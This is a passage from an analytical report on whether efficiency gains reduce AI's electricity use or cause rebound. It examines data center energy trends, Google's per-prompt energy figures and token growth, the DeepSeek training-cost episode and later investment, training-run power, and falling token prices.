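The finding that data centers' electricity use stayed flat is also less certain than the figures suggest. *How much energy do data centers use?*, which draws on a review of 258 published estimates, accepts only two research groups' global models as credible. One puts electricity use in 2020 at 196 TWh and the other at 400 TWh. Even if electricity use had doubled since 2010, it would have grown far more slowly than the amount of computing data centers did.

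### Where the savings came from

Better chips did more computing with each unit of electricity. Koomey reports that the energy intensity of servers fell to a quarter of its 2010 level. Older servers also drew nearly full power while idle, a waste that newer ones reduced. Yet the published totals imply that the average server, with its share of storage and network equipment, used slightly more electricity in 2018 than in 2010. The chips saved electricity mainly because each server could do more, so operators needed fewer.

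Virtualization let operators use that extra capacity by dividing one physical server into several virtual ones, so that programs which used to need a machine each could share one. Suppose a server draws half of its full power when idle, and its draw rises linearly from there with its workload. At 10% of capacity it draws 55% of full power, so five such servers draw 2.75 times the full power of one. A single server doing all their work would run at 50% of capacity and draw 75% of full power, 73% less than the five servers. Across the industry, the number of servers per workload fell by a factor of five.

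The move to large cloud sites made it easier to share servers. A company with its own server room has to buy enough machines for its busiest hour, while a cloud provider can use the same machines for customers who are busy at different times. Shehabi and colleagues estimate that companies' internal data centers used over 60% of US server electricity in 2014 but a little over 10% in 2023. Google, which runs some of the largest sites, said in 2020 that it got about seven times as much computing from the same energy as five years earlier, according to ITPro Today's *Climate Fears About Cloud Computing Have Been Vastly Overstated*.

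Large sites also need less electricity for cooling and power delivery. Mytton's *Data center energy and AI in 2025* reports that average PUE (a site's total electricity use divided by that of its computers) fell from 2.5 in 2007 to 1.58 in 2023, though it changed little in the last few of those years. That fall cut the total electricity needed to run a given set of computers by 37%.

Many of these efficiency gains could happen only once. A PUE cannot go below 1, and *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that US sites for AI equipment already average 1.145. Removing all of their remaining overhead would save less than 13% of their energy. A server that virtualization has taken from 10% to 50% of capacity can at most double its work. Companies that have closed their server rooms have already made that saving. Chips and software can keep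 improving for longer, although chips will eventually reach physical limits too.

### The turn after 2016

Masanet's team did not expect the plateau to last on its own. They estimated that known efficiency measures could absorb one more doubling of computing work after 2018, which ITPro Today said would take three to four years. US data centers' electricity use was already rising. Shehabi and colleagues estimated it at 58 TWh in 2014, about 60 TWh in 2016 and 76 TWh in 2018. By 2023 it had reached 176 TWh, or 4.4% of US electricity use.

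This time Berkeley Lab's own forecast was too low. In the main scenario of its 2016 report, electricity use stayed level until 2020, and in the efficiency scenarios it fell. The lab now estimates that use was above all of those scenarios in each year from 2018 to 2020, and attributes this to the rise of AI.

AI accounts for roughly half of the 118 TWh increase since 2014. Servers with AI chips used under 2 TWh in 2017 and over 40 TWh in 2023, and adding overhead at the national average brings the 2023 figure to about 56 TWh. Use by conventional servers rose from about 30 TWh to nearly 60 TWh over the same years. A Berkeley Lab news release (2025) attributed the growth in this period "largely" to AI servers, but this gives conventional servers too little weight.

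Shehabi and colleagues projected that US data centers would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7 to 12% of US electricity. The range is wide mostly because it is uncertain how many AI chips companies will install and how heavily they will use them.

The June 2026 edition by Smith and colleagues estimates that data centers used 192 TWh in 2024. This was at the low end of the previous edition's projection because companies had installed fewer AI chips than earlier data showed, and the chips that answer users' requests seemed to be less busy. The central estimate is 464 TWh for 2028 and 649 TWh for 2030, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh for 2030. AI servers would use 55% of all data center electricity in 2030, not counting their cooling. These projections assume that current trends continue, and do not model a shortage of grid power or a technological breakthrough.

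### Two readings of the plateau

One interpretation is that efficiency held electricity use down in the 2010s and could do so again. The timing of the later increase gives this some support. Conventional servers began to use more electricity as the one-time savings were running out, even though they had no sudden new use comparable to AI.

AI data centers may also have one-time savings to make. Smith and colleagues assume that servers answering AI requests will run at only about 20% of capacity in 2030, because operators have to buy enough of them for the busiest hours. They also assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power. If a working one draws 70%, the middle of the range in the 2024 edition, then these servers will use more than half of their electricity while idle. Operators could fill the quiet hours with less urgent work, much as virtualization filled idle servers in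 the 2010s. But the capacity figure comes from industry experts, and Smith and colleagues found no reliable data to confirm it. The idle power figure comes from measurements by Brookhaven National Laboratory, although some experts suspect that idle servers in commercial use could draw as much as 50%. In a scenario where servers run at 30% of capacity and draw 30% of their rated power when idle, data center electricity use in 2030 is about a fifth higher.

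The other reading is that AI demand differs from earlier demand for computing. In *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, Philipp Wiesner and colleagues argue that the earlier demand had natural limits. Search, social media and video streaming each grew quickly and then slowed as markets matured, because people have only so much attention. Efficiency gains could therefore catch up with demand.

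Wiesner and colleagues see no such limit for AI models that reason through a problem in many steps before answering. These models give better answers when they have more computation to explore and check possible solutions. Developers can also train them on problems where a computer grades the result, so the supply of human writing no longer limits useful training. Wiesner and colleagues expect developers to put efficiency gains toward deeper reasoning and wider use, even if hardware became 10 times more efficient and software 1,000 times.

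The first half of this argument is weaker than the second. Storage capacity grew 26-fold during the plateau, and conventional servers used twice as much electricity in 2023 as in 2017, which suggests that demand for computing was not saturated. A limit on attention may have slowed particular services without limiting computing as a whole.

The point about attention is more convincing for AI. A person can watch only one film at a time but can set many AI agents to work at once. Still, people who could use more computation may not be willing to pay for it. Wiesner and colleagues themselves describe progress as depending on exponential growth in computing. If each improvement takes ten times as much computation as the last, most customers will eventually stop paying for better answers.

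If efficiency gains cut all costs equally, backfire requires a demand elasticity above 1, meaning customers spend more in total on AI as it gets cheaper. Spending can keep rising this way for years while AI is a small part of the economy, but not forever. Wiesner and colleagues do not estimate an elasticity for AI or for earlier computing.

### Rebound during the flat years

As with Scottish iron, the size of the rebound depends on how much computing people would have used without the efficiency gains. The large growth in computing work therefore doesn't establish a large rebound on its own, and flat electricity use alone doesn't rule out backfire. The table applies the standard rebound formula to the published totals for 2010 and 2018, under different assumptions about how much computing would have grown without the gains.

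| Computing work in 2018 without the gains | Electricity in 2018 without the gains | Rebound |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 times the 2010 level, as actually happened | 1,261 TWh | 0% |
| 3 times | 582 TWh | 23% |
| 2 times | 388 TWh | 44% |
| 1.5 times | 291 TWh | 65% |
| No growth | 194 TWh | 107% |

Efficiency gains backfired only if computing would have grown by less than 6% in eight years with electricity use per unit of work stuck at its 2010 level. Such slow growth seems unlikely, since smartphones were spreading and businesses were moving their records and sales online. If the higher estimates are right and electricity use doubled, backfire is harder to rule out, because it requires only that computing would have less than doubled without the efficiency gains.

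A rebound near zero is just as unlikely. Without the efficiency gains, doing the same work in 2018 would have taken five times as many servers and over 1,000 TWh more electricity. Many free services that depend on cheap computing, such as online video, would have been smaller or would have charged their users. A rebound between a quarter and three quarters fits the evidence, but the totals alone cannot narrow that range.

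These figures cover only electricity used inside data centers. Cheap computing also changed energy use elsewhere, for example by letting some people work from home and helping companies sell more goods. *A short framing article about energy use and AI, just released* (2026) presents Koomey's work with Masanet on the same problem for AI, which could make oil and gas cheaper to extract or help power grids use more renewable energy. Koomey and Masanet conclude that nobody can know in advance whether AI will raise or lower net energy use in the long term.

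## Google's falling energy per prompt and rising electricity use

Google has published figures for both the energy used per AI request and the electricity used by its whole business, which lets us compare efficiency and total use within one company. A typical text request to Gemini, Google's AI assistant, took 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier, but Google's data centers used 38% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024.

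### How Google measured a prompt

Most earlier figures for the energy used per prompt (the message a user sends) came from outside the companies that run AI assistants. Some researchers multiplied a chip's rated power by its assumed usage, and others ran openly available models on test machines. The results varied widely. For one version of the Llama model, two testing methods gave about 0.3 and 1.7 watt-hours (Wh, thousandths of a kilowatt-hour) per prompt.

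Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, recorded the power that Google's machines drew while serving Gemini. They included every model involved, even those that only sort and route prompts. They added up the energy used over a day or more, including cooling and other overhead, and divided it by the number of prompts. The result for May 2025 was 0.24 Wh per prompt, enough to run a television for just under nine seconds.

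AI chips used 58% of this energy, and the ordinary processors and memory alongside them used 25%. Idle machines kept ready for surges in demand used 10%, and cooling and other overhead used 8%. Many earlier studies counted only the energy used by busy AI chips. Google could have reported a lower figure, 0.10 Wh, by counting the same way and including only its most efficient data centers.

The figure covers only text prompts and excludes training, data storage, users' own devices and networks outside Google. *Google study directly measures electricity, water use and greenhouse emissions* notes that Google did not name the models it measured, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

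The most important limitation is that 0.24 Wh is a median. Elsworth and colleagues rank the models by average energy per prompt, find the model that handles the prompt at the halfway point, and report that model's average. They prefer this to the mean because a small number of prompts use a great deal of energy, and that number changes over time. The median is reasonable for describing what a typical user does, but total electricity use depends on the mean, which the paper does not give.

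Suppose Gemini had just two models, one using 0.24 Wh per prompt and the other 5 Wh. If the small model handled 45% of prompts, the median by Google's method would be 5 Wh and the mean 2.9 Wh. If its share then rose to 55%, the median would drop to 0.24 Wh, a 21-fold fall, while the mean would fall by only 17%. There is no evidence that this happened at Google, but the paper lists smaller models, such as Gemini Flash, among the likely reasons for the improvement.

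### The 33-fold fall

A 33-fold fall to 0.24 Wh implies that the median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024. That is high compared with the 3 Wh or so that the researcher Alex de Vries estimated in 2023 for a prompt to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. His estimate relied on published hardware specifications, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that Google began with a lot of waste, which it can remove only once.

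Elsworth and colleagues attribute a 23-fold reduction to better models and a 1.4-fold reduction to keeping machines busier. Multiplied, these give a 32-fold reduction, nearly the whole fall. They give no separate factor for newer chips, although the IEA credits hardware as well as model design. Either new chips contributed little that year or the factor for better models includes some of the chips' effect.

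Other companies' figures make 0.24 Wh plausible as a rough estimate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh in 2025, without explaining the calculation. Microsoft researchers estimated a median of 0.34 Wh for very large models. The 33-fold fall has less support. In 2026, Google's *Innovating across our operations and supply chain* still gave no figure newer than its comparison of May 2024 with May 2025, even though models that reason at length had spread widely since then. Google notes there that nobody has independently verified the estimates and that energy per prompt may change as models and users' behavior change.

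### Electricity and token counts

Google's electricity use is better documented. S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026) reports that Google's data centers used 42 TWh in 2025, more than double the 2022 figure. New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* reports that the company's total use of 43.6 TWh was 11.8 TWh more than in 2024, and that data centers accounted for over 97% of it. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* found no reason to change the total energy figure for Google's parent company, Alphabet, which was 44 TWh including fuel, though this kind of review is less thorough than a full examination.

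Growth in Google's electricity use has also sped up. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that the company's use rose by 27% in 2024 and 37% in 2025, to about 3.5 times its 2019 level. Growth averaged about 23% a year from 2019 to 2025.

The number of tokens Google processes has grown much faster. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) gives the totals for each May, and its *Q3 earnings call* gives two in between.

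| Announced | Tokens per month | Compared with May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 9.7 trillion | 1 |
| May 2025 | about 480 trillion | 49 times |
| July 2025 | 980 trillion | 101 times |
| October 2025 | over 1,300 trillion | 134 times |
| May 2026 | over 3,200 trillion | 330 times |

The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that these totals mostly measure computing effort, not how much people use AI or what they get from it. A reasoning model may generate thousands of reasoning tokens before it gives a short answer. This matters less for estimating electricity use, which depends on computing effort. But the totals combine tokens from small and large models, and a small model uses far less energy per token.

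### Did use outrun efficiency?

Between May 2024 and May 2025, the number of tokens Google processed rose 49-fold, while the energy used by a median prompt fell by a factor of 33. If energy per token had fallen by the same factor across all of Google's services, the electricity used to process tokens would still have risen by about 50%.

The assumption could be wrong in either direction. If the typical prompt used twice as many tokens in 2025 as in 2024, energy per token fell 66-fold, and the electricity used for tokens fell by a quarter. If Google's other AI services became only 10 times more efficient per token, the electricity used for tokens rose nearly fivefold. The published data are therefore not enough to determine even whether this electricity use went up or down that year.

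There is no energy figure for the following year, but the token count rose 6.7-fold between May 2025 and May 2026. Energy per token would have had to fall almost fivefold for the electricity used to process those tokens to grow by only 38%, the increase in Google's data center electricity use in 2025.

The figures also don't show how much of the 42 TWh went to AI. The same data centers run web search, YouTube and email, and serve Google's cloud customers. The Gemini app's text prompts probably account for little of the total. According to The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building "much larger base models"*, the app had 950 million monthly users in mid-2026. If each user sent ten text prompts a day at the median of 0.24 Wh, the prompts would use 0.8 TWh a year, or 2% of the data centers' 2025 use. Even if the mean energy per prompt were five times the median,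 the share would be 10%.

At the 2024 level of 8 Wh per prompt, the same prompts would need about 27 TWh a year. Google would hardly have offered a free assistant at that scale, so some of Gemini's growth must depend on the efficiency gain. The rebound for text prompts could be large, but it would reach backfire only if people were sending more than 33 times as many prompts as they would have without the gain. That is possible for such a new product, but the figures are not enough to establish it.

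Google's account of its savings leaves out this problem. Brandt (2026), in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, writes that efficient hardware and software, together with clean energy purchases, kept the company's carbon footprint from being five times larger in 2025. This compares actual emissions with a scenario in which Google took none of those steps. If that scenario assumes the same amount of computing, the comparison repeats the simple engineering estimate and does not account for rebound.

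Google would also probably use any spare power immediately, so an efficiency gain would not reduce its total electricity use. On an Alphabet call with investors in November 2026, Google's head of energy, Amanda Peterson Corio, said that demand for computing had "collided with grid and supply chain constraints" over the past year (Alphabet, 2026).

### Where the gains come from

The largest gains have come from changes to the models. A mixture-of-experts model is divided into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. Elsworth and colleagues say this can cut computation and data transfer by a factor of 10 to 100. Google also trains small models on the output of large ones, a method called distillation, and uses the small ones to answer users. Low-precision arithmetic uses fewer bits for each of a model's numbers. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the data a chip has to move.

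Other savings come from how the machines handle requests. To generate a token, a chip must fetch the model's weights from memory. With batching, it processes many prompts together and fetches the weights once for all of them. Larger batches save more energy but make each user wait longer. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them, which can be quicker than having the large model generate them one at a time. Google also moves models between machines as demand shifts, so fewer chips sit idle.

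These methods save machine time as well as energy, which makes a large rebound more likely. Elsworth and colleagues also tracked emissions that come mostly from manufacturing the machines, and divided them among prompts by machine time. Those emissions fell 36-fold per prompt, mainly because each prompt needed less machine time. The cost of the machines per prompt probably fell by a similar factor, so the Gemini gain is close to the case where all costs fall together.

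Chips improve more slowly, with performance per watt rising 30–40% a year, or 14- to 29-fold in a decade. The IEA notes that the gains have been uneven and are slowing as transistors get harder to shrink. Google's AI chips have improved faster than average. Ironwood, the newest one in the 2025 paper, is 30 times more energy-efficient than the first that Google offered to customers, which The Heart of Tech's *Google's Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two* dates to 2018. That works out at roughly 60% a year. Across all its data centers, Google reports over six times as much computing per unit of electricity as five years earlier, a gain of about 43% a year.

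As chips use less energy per calculation, moving data between chips and memory accounts for a growing share of energy use. Manufacturers are responding by stacking memory on top of processors and replacing electrical links with optical ones. The IEA expects optical links between chips to come into use from about 2027 or 2028, and says their effect on total electricity use is uncertain.

Google can save little more electricity by making its data center buildings more efficient. Its average PUE is 1.09, while a 2025 industry survey found an average of 1.54. Brandt correctly describes this as 83% less overhead energy, but the total electricity used to run the same computers is 29% lower. Removing all of Google's remaining overhead would save only another 8%.

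### From short answers to agents

All these gains lower the energy needed for a given task, but people are giving AI systems much more demanding tasks. The IEA has compared several kinds of task, counting only the electricity used by graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common AI chips.

| Task | GPU electricity | Compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Short text, medium-sized model | 0.05 Wh | 1 |
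| Short text, large mixture-of-experts model | 0.31 Wh | 6 times |
| Agent task, no reasoning | 1.14 Wh | 23 times |
| Text with reasoning | 7.6 Wh | about 150 times |
| Agent task with reasoning | 50 Wh | 1,000 times |

Every row except the second uses the same medium-sized model, so the range from 0.05 to 50 Wh comes almost entirely from how much the model reads and writes. The agent tasks involve four to six consecutive calls to the model. The IEA says that generating a high-resolution image can take ten times as much energy as a short text answer, but still far less than generating a video.

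The ratios are more useful than the absolute figures. The text results come from a public benchmark that, as Elsworth and colleagues note, handles one prompt at a time. Commercial services batch prompts and should use less energy per prompt, but the figures leave out cooling, idle machines and ordinary processors. The agent figures are estimates scaled up from token counts, and the IEA presents them only as orders of magnitude.

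Even so, a small change in the mix of requests can outweigh a large gain in efficiency. If one request in a thousand is a 50 Wh agent task and the rest are 0.05 Wh text answers, the agent task uses half of all the energy. If agent tasks rise to 2% of requests, the mean reaches about 1.05 Wh, 21 times the figure for text alone. The median stays at 0.05 Wh in both cases, so a company could report a falling median while its mean energy per request rose sharply.

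The IEA also observes that competition pushes companies to offer more capable models than many tasks require, so a method that uses less energy may exist without anyone choosing it.

### What the planned capacity is for

The IEA uses a simple calculation to show how little electricity ordinary text queries need. It assumes 10 billion queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches and four times the number of prompts ChatGPT reportedly received daily in mid-2025. It also assumes that each query uses 1 Wh, four times Google's median, to allow for some heavier requests. The total is 10 gigawatt-hours a day, or about 3.6 TWh a year, which is less than 1% of the 485 TWh the world's data centers used in 2025.

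Supplying them would take a little over 0.4 GW of constant power, while leading AI companies are each seeking tens of gigawatts. The increase in electricity use at Google's data centers in a single year was more than three times that 3.6 TWh. Most of the planned capacity must therefore be for something other than short text answers.

AI agents could add substantially to electricity demand. Ten billion agent tasks a day at 50 Wh each would use about 183 TWh a year, or 21 GW of constant power. But this would require both enormous demand and little further progress in efficiency. If energy per task kept falling tenfold a year, agents would have to perform 100 billion tasks a day one year later to use the same power.

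Outside developers and businesses also use Google's computers. In May 2026, they were sending about 19 billion tokens a minute through its programming interfaces. Their tokens would make up roughly a quarter of the monthly total, if the total includes them. Over 375 cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in the previous year. Pichai (2026) reported in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that cloud revenue had grown by 82% in a year, helped by demand for AI infrastructure. Customers who rent that infrastructure can run their own models on it, and Google's count may not include their tokens.

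Training is the other possible major cause of the rise in electricity use. Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, has said that Gemini's next big improvement depends on much larger base models, and the company now expects to invest $195–205 billion in 2026. The IEA says that no company that has published its energy per query has explained how it will divide its planned capacity between training, agents, video and other uses. If most of the new capacity is for training, even another 33-fold fall in energy per prompt would barely change the total. If most is for agents, the total depends much more on how many extra tasks people run as each one gets cheaper.

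## DeepSeek's cheap model and the investment that followed

By January 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had built a model that roughly matched leading American ones, and it reported a training cost of under $6 million. On January 27, shares in chipmakers and power companies fell sharply because many investors expected this gain in efficiency to reduce AI's demand for chips and power. But over the next two years, the largest technology companies spent record amounts on data centers.

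### What the $5.6 million covered

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) estimates that training V3 cost $5.576 million. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The estimate covers only chip time for the final version. It excludes earlier research and test runs, as well as R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 and released in January 2025.

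DeepSeek used several techniques to reduce computation or the time chips spent waiting for each other. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with low-precision 8-bit numbers. It also scheduled the work so that chips exchanged data while calculating. Another technique compresses what the model stores about earlier tokens, which mainly saves memory when people use the finished model.

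A standard rule is that training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use. DeepSeek's model used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checks DeepSeek's report against similar formulas, which give 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. The low cost is therefore believable and did not require a break with known scaling laws.

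Comparisons with American models can exaggerate DeepSeek's saving. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 115 times as much computation as V3 and cost $340 million, and attributes the gap to V3's architecture. But GPT-4.5 was also more capable. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine many tests into one capability scale and place GPT-4.5 well above GPT-4o, which V3 roughly matched.

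### The selloff and two predictions

Nvidia's shares fell 17% on January 27, erasing close to $600 billion in market value, which NBC DFW reported was the biggest drop ever for a US company. Good (2025), writing for S&P Global, reports that the power producer Vistra fell more than 28% and Constellation nearly 21%. Both had soared in 2024 on hopes of selling electricity to data centers. Utilities as a whole fell only 3.6%, and Morningstar's *AI Stock Rout* notes that Southern, Duke Energy and American Electric Power closed higher.

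Analysts at the bank Jefferies wrote that day that DeepSeek's model cast doubt on forecasts of US electricity demand. Analysts at Evercore ISI thought it eased AI's most pressing bottleneck, the lack of energy, but added that cheaper AI might spread faster and still support higher demand for power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited the Jevons paradox in a post on X and predicted that use of AI would soar as it became more efficient and accessible.

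Nadella's prediction was about the use of AI rather than its electricity use. He also had a commercial interest in the prediction, since Microsoft sells AI computing.

A model that is cheap to train can still be expensive to run. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) points out that R1's long reasoning takes much more computation per query than earlier models needed. R1 also has almost 700 billion parameters, and holding them takes several GPUs with large memories. Investors who expected power demand to fall were assuming that savings in training would carry over to AI as a whole.

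### Spending after the selloff

The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025, even with tightening bottlenecks* reports that capital spending by five large technology companies rose to more than $400 billion in 2025, and projects a further 75% rise in 2026. More recent figures in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) are in line with that. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone expected to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, and the figures imply that they spent about $250 billion in 2024.

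The companies' $730 billion would pay for about 16 GW of capacity at $45,000 per kilowatt, the middle of the IEA's range for a cutting-edge AI data center. They will add less than that because they also spend on other things. About a third of Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was outside its cloud business.

Companies had planned some of this investment before the selloff, so DeepSeek's low training cost cannot have caused it. Milwaukee Independent notes that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had announced Stargate, a partnership to spend up to $500 billion on AI infrastructure, the week before. Meta had also raised its 2025 spending plan to as much as $65 billion, according to Fox Business' *China's DeepSeek derails Nasdaq, Nvidia, AI darlings*.

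Those early plans do not explain all of the later investment. Meta expects to invest $135–145 billion in 2026, more than double its 2025 plan. The four companies' combined forecast rose by at least $80 billion between January and July 2026. By then they had other reasons to invest, including reasoning models, agents and fast-growing cloud sales, so the increase cannot be credited to DeepSeek either.

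Meta gives the clearest evidence that efficiency encourages investment. Fitzgerald quotes the company telling investors in October 2026 that its Muse models take a lot of computing to run. Meta expects their cost efficiency to improve more than tenfold within a year, which would make them profitable once revenue grows. It is therefore buying machines partly because it expects them to do much more work later, and would probably find the spending harder to justify otherwise.

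The years after January 2025 contradict the prediction that cheaper training would soon reduce demand for chips and power. They are weaker evidence for backfire, since nobody can observe how much companies would have spent without the efficiency gains. DeepSeek is also a poor test case because its techniques continued an existing trend, although share prices changed much more suddenly than the technology.

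### Why developers reinvest the savings

Algorithmic efficiency has been improving for years. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that training an image classifier to the level of AlexNet, a landmark 2012 model, took 44 times less computation by 2019, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a later estimate of about threefold a year for newer models. Ho and colleagues now estimate about sixfold a year.

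Ho and colleagues treat a model's capability, C, as depending on training computation, F, and the quality of the algorithms, b:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same methods gives an average estimate of 0.168 for k, the benefit from extra computation. Among the most capable models, better algorithms add about 0.297 to b each year. A developer could therefore reach the same capability a year later with about one-sixth of the computation, because e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) is about six.

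The same equation shows how much model improvement a developer gives up by taking the saving. Ho and colleagues find that the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The last row of the table follows from their figures.

| Choice after a year of better algorithms | Training computation | Capability gain |
|---|---|---|
| Keep capability the same | one sixth | none |
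| Keep computation the same | no change | about 0.3 |
| Keep pace with the best models | about 4.5 times | about 0.55 |

The sixfold rate is very uncertain. Estimates from different sets of Meta models range from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year. Across most of that range, developers face the same choice between keeping the saving and using it to build a better model.

Competition discourages developers from choosing the cheaper model. The top ten models in the study were within about 0.2 units of each other, which equals four to five months of progress. A developer that used its algorithmic gains only to cut costs would soon drop out of that group and could lose customers. All developers might prefer to spend less, but each has reason to keep spending while the others do. They can also adopt new algorithms quickly by using a better training method in their next model.

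Luccioni and colleagues describe a similar rivalry between countries. They attribute DeepSeek's low use of computation mostly to US export limits on chips. But they argue that trade disputes also lead countries to duplicate each other's chip factories and training infrastructure, which uses more energy and materials.

Rivalry can produce a large rebound even if customers respond only weakly to lower prices. If a developer spends the same amount on training every year, on the same kind of machines, better algorithms don't reduce its electricity use. The rebound is then 100%, assuming the developer would have had the same budget without the better algorithms.

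But rivalry might have pushed budgets up even without better algorithms, because buying more chips would have been the main way to get ahead. On the estimates above, maintaining the recent pace with computation alone would take about 26 times as much computation each year. No company could afford that for long, so progress would have slowed. Developers might then have spent even more to stay ahead, which would imply a rebound below 100%, or investors might have lost interest, which could imply backfire.

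### The power used by training runs

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded to a similar disclosure from OpenAI with data on how Claude's training had improved. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and he credited rapid algorithmic progress. That threshold is less than a third of Du's figure for GPT-4.5, released in early 2025.

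Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the computation used for Claude, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. If estimates for recent models are too high, studies that rely on them will tend to understate how fast algorithms are improving.

The statement covers most Claude models but not necessarily the largest. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post about the announcement, Vladimir Nesov suggests that Anthropic's largest released model may have taken about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and guesses that the next could take 1.5 × 10²⁷. These are an outsider's guesses, but they fit what Anthropic has disclosed.

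Developers usually keep training computation secret and rarely publish the power it draws, but DeepSeek's figures allow a rough estimate. The table assumes that each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.4 kW, about twice the chip's own rating. It also assumes that the other runs last three months and use as much energy per operation as V3.

| Training run | Operations | Energy | Average power |
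|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (57 days) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 GWh | 3 MW |
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10²⁶ | 120 GWh | 54 MW |
| GPT-4.5 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 450 GWh | 205 MW |
| Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next large model | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 1,800 GWh | 810 MW |

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and newer chips need less energy. With three times the performance per watt, the last run would draw about 270 MW, which is still more than the estimate for GPT-4.5. Better algorithms have probably lowered the power needed to train many leading models, but there is no good evidence that they have lowered it for the largest runs.

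Final training runs are also a small part of the total. A run of 10²⁶ operations would use about 0.12 TWh, or 0.3% of the electricity that Google's data centers used in 2025. Most of the industry's new capacity must be for other work, such as research experiments and serving users. When a final run needs fewer chips, the developer can use the remaining chips for that work, so its total electricity use may not fall.

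### Whether to count rebound in AI's footprint

Luccioni and colleagues argue that most accounts of AI's environmental footprint are too narrow because they cover only data centers and hardware. Cheaper AI encourages more use, and that use changes what people buy and do. For example, AI can save fuel on each delivery, but faster deliveries encourage people to order more often. Targeted advertising can also lead people to buy things they otherwise wouldn't. The researchers conclude that efficiency alone will not ensure a smaller footprint. They call for companies to disclose much more about how they use AI, and for policies that discourage wasteful use.

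Luccioni and colleagues offer thin evidence for direct rebound. Nvidia shipped 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though GPUs had become more efficient. Like Jevons's figures for coal, this does not show how much use would have risen without the efficiency gains. Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge that AI's contribution to growth is hard to separate from other causes, and that the Jevons paradox can oversimplify those causes.

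The best sceptical reply is that similar warnings have been wrong before, as Koomey and Masanet argued in 2021. David Patterson and colleagues predicted in 2022 that the carbon footprint of training would level off and then shrink. Luccioni and colleagues cite both papers but answer that AI may not follow the path of earlier computing. The growth of AI's electricity use since then supports their answer, but it does not disprove Patterson's prediction, which was only about emissions from training.

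A data center's measured electricity use already includes the electricity for extra queries people send because AI has become cheaper, so adding direct rebound would count that electricity twice. Estimates of how much an efficiency gain has saved, such as Google's estimate of the emissions it has avoided, should account for direct rebound.

Effects outside data centers need a separate count, but some reduce energy use. Luccioni and colleagues cite a study based on Google Maps data in which AI-assisted navigation cut emissions by 3.4% on average. An estimate of AI's footprint that included extra deliveries but left out these savings would be too high.

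## How AI use responds when token prices fall

When an efficiency gain cuts every cost of AI by the same percentage, it raises total energy use (backfire) only if the price elasticity of demand is above 1. Estimates of this elasticity from 2025 and 2026 run from almost zero to nearly 7. They differ widely mainly because they compare different things, and the highest ones also contain an arithmetic error.

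### What has happened to token prices

The price of a given level of AI capability has fallen fast. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) finds that models about as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, became roughly 1,000 times cheaper within two years. Du estimates that prices halve about every 13 months for cheap models and every 19 months for mid-priced ones, although neither trend fits the data closely.

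Prices for the most expensive models show no clear downward trend, and some have risen. According to the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz, Anthropic priced its Fable 5 model at $50 per million output tokens, double the price of Opus 5. Customers who always move to the best model may never pay less per token, even though each token is more useful to them.

The average price paid therefore depends on which models customers choose. Demirer and colleagues tracked it on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models. In 2025 it stayed near $1 per million input tokens and moved between $2 and $4 for output, while the typical token came from a steadily more capable model. These figures leave out discounts for cached tokens, which are parts of a prompt that the model has already processed and can reuse. YipitData's *What Can Nearly 2 Quadrillion Annualized Tokens Tell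 Us About LLM Pricing* (2026), which accounts for caching, reports that average prices fell 39% in the second half of 2025 but only 6% in the first five months of 2026.

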